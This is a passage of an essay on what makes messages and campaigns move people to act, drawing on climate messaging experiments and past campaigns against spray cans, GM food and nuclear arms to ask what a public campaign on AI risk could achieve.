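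In the most consistently effective approach, participants learned about successful climate campaigns, were told that taking part makes people happier, and were asked to write about such experiences. This raised public advocacy by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up studies suggested that it worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that action can succeed, but that the promise of good feelings was also necessary. Messages that paired efficacy with fear and injustice were less effective.

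| Approach | What it increased | What it failed to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Making climate change feel closer (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Belief | Tree planting |
| Writing a letter to a future generation (both studies) | Policy support, financial advocacy | Tree planting, political advocacy |
| Upsetting information (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Willingness to share information | Tree planting |
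| Past successes and the pleasure of taking part (Goldwert and colleagues) | Public, political and financial advocacy | |
| Keeping American nature pure and sacred (Goldwert and colleagues) | All three, including real donations | |
| Patriotic duty (Goldwert and colleagues) | Letters to representatives | |
| Other benefits of climate policy, such as jobs and health (Goldwert and colleagues) | Nothing measured | All three kinds of advocacy |
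| Americans' shared guilt for past emissions (Goldwert and colleagues) | Nothing measured | All three kinds of advocacy |

Among people who saw no message, 41% wrote a letter. The patriotic message multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise the share to about 47%. The 41% may be more striking than the increase, because far fewer Americans write to Congress about the climate in ordinary life. Participants had the form in front of them and didn't have to find an address, much as the homeowners in Columbus had an order form for a radon test.

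Other answers are hard to believe. In the same group, 65% committed to attending climate marches, but only 16% said they had shared a video online. The best approach had its largest effect on public advocacy, which included such promises. The effects may also fade quickly. Goldwert and colleagues found no differences between the groups two weeks later, but only about a quarter of participants answered the second survey, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting effect.

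Political identity mattered too. Many of the approaches worked on Democrats, but most did little for Republicans. One exception was the appeal to purity, which raised financial advocacy among Republicans by 7 points. A campaign that tests its messages only on its own supporters could miss these differences.

### When the message left the laboratory

In *Tell don’t ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) tested messages on people who hadn't signed up for a study. Working with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, they showed Facebook advertisements for local talks to more than 350,000 people in and around Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements politely asked people to come, and others told them not to stand by idly. Each had a picture of a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people.

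LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that telling people to act got more clicks than asking them, especially with a picture of a flood. Yet people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite request. Their opinions of a message were a poor guide to its effect, which is another reason to be careful with rankings of AI messages based on what people say would move them.

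Few people clicked on any version of the advertisement. The best click rates were about 2% in one city and 1.5% in the other two, according to Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”* (2026). Shreedhar says in an LSE interview, *Tell, don't ask* (2026), that the researchers couldn't measure attendance. If one in twenty of those who clicked had turned up, the best advertisement would have brought in one person for every 1,000 who saw it. Some people may have clicked because they disliked Extinction Rebellion and wanted to see what it was doing.

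News about disruptive protests can make an issue more prominent without making readers more willing to act. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British experiment in which 2,573 people each read a news article about a disruptive protest and 649 read none. Those who read one were more likely to name the environment as a top problem, and support for environmental policies was 3% higher among them. But the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5% lower, and neither concern about climate change nor willingness to act measurably changed.

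*Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* reports better results from a longer experiment. People recorded their actions in an app, and those who received moral arguments recorded 34% more civic and political acts than those who didn't. But these acts included reading about climate change and talking to friends, and the two groups differed less in how often they did anything at all, with 18 active days out of 56 compared with 16. Still, eight weeks of contact is closer to belonging to a campaign than reading one message is.

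Some promising ideas for getting people to act together on climate change failed. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters to American parents that an AI system had written as if from 2050, some in the voice of the parent's own child. Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for future generations than those who read a factual report, but the letters had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised chatbot that discussed climate actions with people who were already concerned about climate change. Those who used the chatbot planned more high-impact changes to their own lives than those who searched the web, but it had no reliable effect on their willingness to act collectively.

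Remshard and colleagues' chatbot gave advice about carbon emissions. The chatbots that got many British people to sign petitions did better, but they were meant to get signatures. If people act on a message at all, they mostly seem to do the thing it is about.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

The campaigns against spray cans and GM food are famous because they got results. Anyone who studies only successful campaigns will find features they share, but failed campaigns may have had those features too.

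Suppose there have been 200 campaigns against new technologies, of which 160 used frightening images and 40 didn't. If one in ten of each kind succeeded, there would be 16 successes with frightening images and 4 without. A researcher who looked only at those 20 successes would find that 80% had used frightening images and might recommend them, even though the images made no difference. To discover this, she would also have to look at the 180 failures, most of which will have left few records.

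A few well-documented campaigns failed. American campaigners used many of the same arguments against GM food as Europeans did, but farmers planted GM crops widely and most shoppers kept buying the food. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected a measure requiring labels on it, after companies spent heavily to oppose the measure. In 2003 the ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on engineered nanoparticles. Some newspapers ran alarming stories about tiny machines turning the world into "grey goo", but no mass movement or moratorium followed.

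These failures suggest that the message alone has little effect on whether people act together. The difference between Europe and the United States on GM food is easier to explain by the mad cow crisis, labelling rules and cautious supermarkets than by better slogans. But with so few cases, several explanations fit equally well.

Large experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers report every message they tested. For example, the intervention tournament *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* showed that telling people their carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour, although environmental agencies have promoted this for years. A milder version of the problem remains, since the best of 17 messages usually did well partly by luck and will probably do less well next time. Goldwert and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction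 can show whether a message that works on paid volunteers would work on commuters.

### Which of these conditions does AI share?

As in the earlier cases, many people are worried about AI, and much of the danger is still a forecast. In the mid-1970s nobody had observed any damage to the ozone layer. The National Academy of Sciences advised in 1976 that waiting up to two years for more research would do little harm, yet according to Resources, federal agencies began to announce plans for a phase-out within a month. People and governments can evidently act before a danger is certain. AI differs more from the earlier cases in what people can do about the danger.

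| What helped earlier campaigns | Where it was present | Is it true of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap alternative that reduced the danger | Spray cans, GM-free food | For some everyday harms, but not for loss of control |
| Sellers who feared losing ordinary customers | Spray cans, GM food | Partly |
| One short demand | Nuclear freeze | Not yet, since campaigns ask for different things |
| A vote or decision that people could take part in | Nuclear freeze | Yes for data centres, seldom for AI models |
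| Companies that expected to profit from rules | CFCs after 1985 | Possibly |

The most important thing missing for AI is probably a cheap substitute. In 1975 someone like Ruth, the school office manager in Ohio, could have swapped her aerosol hairspray for a pump spray and saved a few cents. Today she could cancel her chatbot subscription, but she would lose something useful, and the company would still have its investors and business customers. She could switch to a more careful company, but she would have trouble judging which one that was, and even the most careful one might be building systems that frighten her.

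People might also be able to put pressure on AI companies through their customers, as shoppers did with Monsanto through supermarkets such as Tesco. Schools, hospitals and employers buy AI systems on other people's behalf, and some of them care what parents, patients and staff think. Parents could ask Ruth's school district to buy only from companies that allow independent safety tests. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work, and it would do little about models that companies use only internally.

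AI companies also have far more to lose than the makers of spray cans did. The EPA estimated that the CFC ban would cost the aerosol industry at most $267 million a year, or roughly $1.5 billion in today's money, a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies now spend on AI. But industries with a lot to lose don't always stay united against regulation. DuPont changed sides when it saw that rules would create a market for its new products, and an AI company that was good at safety testing might gain from a law that required such testing.

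The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent for a campaign to stop AI from escaping human control. Nuclear war and uncontrolled AI both threaten everyone and involve rivalry between powerful countries, and people can't protect themselves from either by changing what they buy. Forsberg dealt with the rivalry by asking both sides to stop at the same time, in a way that each could check. An AI campaign could make a similar demand, and voters could approve it in a few seconds if it was on their ballot. However, the two governments kept building missiles for years even though the freeze campaign had put its demand on ballots and brought a million people to Central Park.
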